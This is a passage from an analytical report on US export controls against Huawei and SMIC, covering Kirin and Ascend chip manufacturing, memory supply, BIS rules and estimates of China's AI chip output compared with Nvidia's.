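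Congress reacted quickly to the phone. On 14 September 2023 ten House Republicans wrote to Estevez to demand full blocking sanctions on Huawei and SMIC, criminal charges against their executives and an end to all their licences. The letter, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC* (2023), also asked BIS to put Huawei on the Entity List with a foreign direct product rule, which BIS had already done in 2020. Raimondo promised to investigate any credible evidence of evasion. In October she called the reports about the chip "incredibly disturbing" and told senators that she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls, as Lim reported.

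At a hearing in March 2024, McCaul asked Estevez whether SMIC had broken the rules. Estevez answered, "Potentially, yes. We will have to assess" (Alper and Freifeld, *China's SMIC may have violated US export curbs to make Huawei chip*, 2024). He would not say whether BIS was investigating (Export Compliance Daily, *China's SMIC Potentially Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*, 2024). By November McCaul was calling SMIC's chips a "smoking gun" and wanted BIS to inspect every SMIC plant in China. He reasoned that SMIC South could not have made the chips if everyone had kept to their licence terms, but SMIC could have used tools it bought before the listing or tools from other countries. Even if it had bought every American machine legally, though, it would have needed a licence under the 2020 rule to supply Huawei.

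The largest penalty to follow was against an American toolmaker, Applied Materials. In February 2026 BIS fined it $252 million, the legal maximum, for shipping about $126 million worth of ion implanters to SMIC without licences. The company had sent partly built machines to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished them and shipped them on to China. The BIS order lists 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022.

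BIS did not link those machines to the Kirin 9000S, and it does not appear to have published any finding against SMIC over the chip. Still, the case shows that SMIC was receiving American equipment until about a year before the phone came out. SMIC is unlikely to have kept such equipment out of every stage of its most advanced production, so it probably needed a licence. Estevez's "potentially, yes" would be an odd answer if BIS had granted one.

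### Later Kirin chips

Huawei moved to SMIC's N+3 process with the Kirin 9030, used in the Mate 80 phones released in November 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process and found it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. Ahmad and Wagner later compared N+3 with N6, an older TSMC process that uses some EUV, and found N+3 slightly denser.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
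|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | worked back from N+3 |
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | Ahmad and Wagner's teardown |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | Ahmad and Wagner's teardown |
| SMIC N+4 | 137.8 | Ahmad and Wagner's projection |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 | Epoch AI |

N+3 has about half the density of N3P, which TSMC uses for current high-end chips. If SMIC achieves the projected density of N+4, it will match the density of the process TSMC used to make the Kirin 9000 in 2020. Ahmad and Wagner expect that step to be harder than the last one because more layers would need quadruple patterning.

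The gap in power use is wider. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 Pro draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores draws 1 watt and performs 20 per cent better on integer calculations. Huawei's core designs account for part of the difference, and SMIC's process for the rest.

The newest chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in October 2026 in the Mate 90 Pro Max. Its design, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, stacks two dies and splits the main circuit blocks between them so that signals travel shorter distances. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die is made on N+3 and the lower on N+2, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

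Huawei puts the Kirin 9050 Pro's density at about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝*, 2026). The new figure looks better than N3P's because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. The average per die is 119 million, lower than Huawei's figure for the older chip. Huawei's counting method is also more generous than that of Ahmad and Wagner, who put the Kirin 9030's process at 113 million.

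Stacking gives Huawei a better phone chip. In the company's own tests, the 9050 Pro's fastest processor cores used 41 per cent less power than its predecessor's at the same performance. But each 9050 Pro takes about 241 square millimetres of silicon, against roughly 140 for the Kirin 9030, so SMIC gets fewer chips from a wafer. The cheaper Mate 90 models use the unstacked Kirin 9030 or 9035 (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told reporters before the launch that China's advanced chip capacity "remains very limited", and that the Ascend AI chips draw on the same capacity.

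## Huawei's domestic supply network and the limits of self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency in chips can mean designing them at home, manufacturing them there too, or doing both with domestic tools and memory. HiSilicon was already designing Huawei's chips when TSMC manufactured them, and SMIC has since taken over manufacturing the phone chips. But SMIC uses foreign machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data, and most of Huawei's HBM has come from South Korea.

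In February 2025, Ren Zhengfei told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies towards over 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

### The suppliers

SMIC, which has been on the BIS Entity List since 2020, makes Huawei's Kirin and Ascend chips. Most figures for its AI chip output come from unnamed sources. Some told CSIS in early 2025 that only about 20 per cent of the Ascend dies on a SMIC wafer worked fully. The Financial Times, citing two others, reported 40 per cent. CSIS suggests that the higher figure may include dies that work with reduced performance.

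CSIS's sources also described how SMIC expanded. It had enough lithography machines but lacked American equipment for etching, deposition and inspection. Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such equipment after telling the sellers that they would make only older chips and had no link to Huawei. They and a Huawei factory in Dongguan then transferred machines to SMIC's most advanced plant, in a deal completed in early 2025. BIS had put SiEn and Pensun on the Entity List in December 2024. If this account is right, SMIC's new domestic capacity relies on American equipment.

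Huawei is building factories too. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They say that Huawei created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and that SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion to build factories for Huawei. They believe Huawei owns those factories but don't state it as fact.

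Huawei relies mainly on CXMT for memory. CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and the state fund Big Fund III invested $2 billion in it. CXMT was not on the Entity List in September 2025, and Patel and colleagues wanted Washington to add it immediately. A smaller company, XMC, also makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI assumes that it produces a tenth as much as CXMT. Epoch expects a third memory maker, SwaySure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. BIS added SwaySure to the Entity List in December 2024.

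Chinese HBM also depends on foreign tools. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, and it can still buy Japanese machines that make the vertical connections through a memory stack.

### Inside the Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, combines two processor dies with 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed the chip, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found dies made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean.

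According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that Epoch calls a shell company. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. The 2020 rule depends on whether the manufacturer knows the chips are for Huawei, so an intermediary that can show the manufacturer its own chip design can get around it.

Government officials told CSIS that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies this way, while Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million. Each 910C needs two dies, and CSIS's industry sources said that about 75 per cent of the chips survived final assembly, so the dies would yield between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make 653,000 910Cs in 2025, so TSMC's dies could have covered them all. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations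 (CFR), a New York think tank, raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the dies in Huawei's recent Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues, however, think SMIC was making Ascend dies in large numbers by then.

Huawei got most of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally because Washington gave so much notice of the controls. Bloomberg learned of the plans in August 2024. The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that last month, out of 13 million that China obtained in total. CSIS called this "attacking without the surprise". Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

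### The American response

The Foundry Rule of January 2025 addressed intermediaries by making foundries presume that an advanced chip from a designer BIS has not approved is a restricted AI chip. The foundry has to show otherwise, so not knowing the final customer is no longer much of a defence. CSIS warned that an approved designer might still pass chips to Huawei, and Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a foundry can rebut the presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

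In May 2025 BIS also warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been made in violation of US export rules, and that anyone who used, sold or serviced them without authorisation risked penalties, even outside the United States. Foreign data centres that also buy Nvidia chips have more to lose by ignoring the warning than Chinese companies that already cannot buy Nvidia's best chips.

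Until September 2025, the Entity List covered only the companies it named. BIS then extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology firms, complained that American companies could end up "chasing ownership records", according to Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025).

In November 2025, BIS suspended its affiliates rule for one year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover a supplier that Huawei funds or staffs but does not own.

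### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Because the chips differ in performance, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, counts as about 0.5 H100-equivalents. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch compares 16-bit calculations instead and counts it as about 0.8.

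| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's chips total 23 million H100-equivalents, an average of 3.9 per chip. Huawei makes 25 per cent as many chips, with an average of 15 per cent of the computing power, so its total is 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's. At the edge of Epoch's uncertainty range, the figure is 6 per cent.

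DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running models, compared with 80 per cent on paper.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the limit because a language model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it writes an answer, and slow memory leaves the processor idle. Huawei designed the 950PR to process the user's prompt, a stage that takes more calculation per byte moved than generating the answer, so the chip can use slower memory. Its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT.

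Epoch's estimate of the number of 910Cs starts from the 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks. It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million, and that production up to the end of 2025 used about 7.6 million, including assembly losses. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 350,000 chips at eight stacks each, of which Epoch estimates 280,000 survive assembly. Epoch adds another 150,000 chips for HBM smuggled in 2025, but it infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls that part highly speculative.

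Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. It assumes that CXMT reaches its planned HBM capacity only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Without these assumptions, the estimate would rise to roughly 960,000, but Huawei's total would still be only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues gave a much larger figure, estimating that more than 5 million 910Cs would be possible in 2026 if Huawei had HBM for every die that SMIC could make. With Chinese HBM alone, they expected 250,000 to 300,000, which is close to Epoch's number. Epoch's total is higher because it includes the 950PR, smuggled memory and a foreign stockpile that lasts into 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025.

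The 5 million figure also depends on SMIC doing well. CSIS reports that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, each with room for about 80 Ascend dies. If the yield is 20 per cent, 75 per cent survive assembly, and SMIC makes nothing else on those lines, that makes 3.6 million 910Cs a year. Even 5 million would equal only about 17 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026. More memory would help Huawei a great deal, but its weaker chips would still leave it far behind.

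### Larger systems and stacked chips

Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

Chinese HBM production should also grow quickly. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Together, these ratios imply that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

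Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, joins up to 8,192. Nvidia's standard rack has 72 chips, all of which can exchange data with one another at full speed. Huawei cannot do that with thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers, and traffic between distant chips has to share switches and may be delayed. The system works well if the software keeps most traffic local. Chip supply still limits how many systems Huawei can build. CFR calculates that even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

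Huawei eventually wants to stack its AI processors as it has stacked the Kirin 9050 Pro. This is part of what it calls Tau Scaling, an effort to cut the time data spends moving and waiting. Cao (2026) reports in *Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law* that Ren considers Tau Scaling crucial for the company's survival because it does not require EUV machines.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and run far hotter. Epoch AI gives the example of a process on which 70 per cent of dies the size of Huawei's Kirin phone chips work. Both dies in a stack have to work, so about half of the stacks would. On the same process, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and fewer than 2 per cent of stacks made from them. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack dies made on a much denser process.

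### Did the sanctions strengthen China's chip industry?

Huawei's leaders say that US export controls helped China's chip industry develop. Udinmwen (2026), in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*, reports that rotating chairman Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu) thanked the American government for enabling China's chip supply chain "to truly grow". Ren Zhengfei expressed similar thanks in a New York Times interview published on 26 November 2026. "Pass on our thanks to him," he said of Donald Trump, and he predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*.

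Spelled out, their argument needs five premises:

1. Before the sanctions, Huawei bought its best chips abroad, so Chinese suppliers lacked a large and demanding customer.
2. The sanctions forced Huawei to buy in China.
3. Huawei's orders, money and engineers helped Chinese suppliers improve.
4. Those suppliers are now better than they would have been without sanctions.
5. They will go on improving until China overtakes the United States.

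HiSilicon depended on TSMC, and Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose sharply after it lost that supply. Chinese AI developers had also preferred foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* counts 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and finds that developers trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware.

The fourth premise is much weaker, since China was already spending heavily on chips before 2019. The government set up the first Big Fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. Ren's goal of 70 per cent by 2028 may not measure quite the same thing, but it hardly suggests that sanctions put China ahead of schedule. The sanctions also kept the best tools from China's chip industry. Industry sources told CSIS that in early 2020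 ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China, and that SMIC planned to develop a process for them with European research labs. SMIC gained Huawei's orders because of the sanctions but had to fill them without EUV.

CFR answers the last premise with output figures. Even if Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, CFR calculates that its computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. CFR called these output assumptions very aggressive, but Epoch AI later also estimated 800,000 chips for 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 1.5 million is lower than CFR's, so the conclusion holds.

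CSIS offers better evidence of what Huawei would have achieved without sanctions than a comparison with Nvidia does. Huawei had an AI chip planned for production at TSMC in 2020, and Chinese officials were pressing state bodies to buy domestic technology. If TSMC had kept making its chips, Huawei might well have taken much of the Chinese market from Nvidia. The sanctions may therefore have both helped Chinese factories and toolmakers and left China with far less computing power.

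Some American critics of the controls make a more modest argument. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling China capable American chips, though not the best ones, to weaken its incentive to develop its own. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed some sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it will deny them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. CFR opposed such sales, estimating that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China computing power that its own annual chip production would not match until 2028 or 2029. Patel and colleagues doubted that sales would reduce China's drive for independence at all.

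The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 pushes Chinese demand back towards Huawei. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which rented them from Oracle and Google. Morrison Foerster explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also need a licence, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

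These companies now have more reason to buy Ascend chips, but Huawei cannot make many more while HBM is scarce, so the extra demand is more likely to raise prices and lengthen waiting times than to increase output. The demand may do more to improve Huawei's software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects that if more Chinese developers have to work with Ascend, they will find faults like these and help Huawei fix them.
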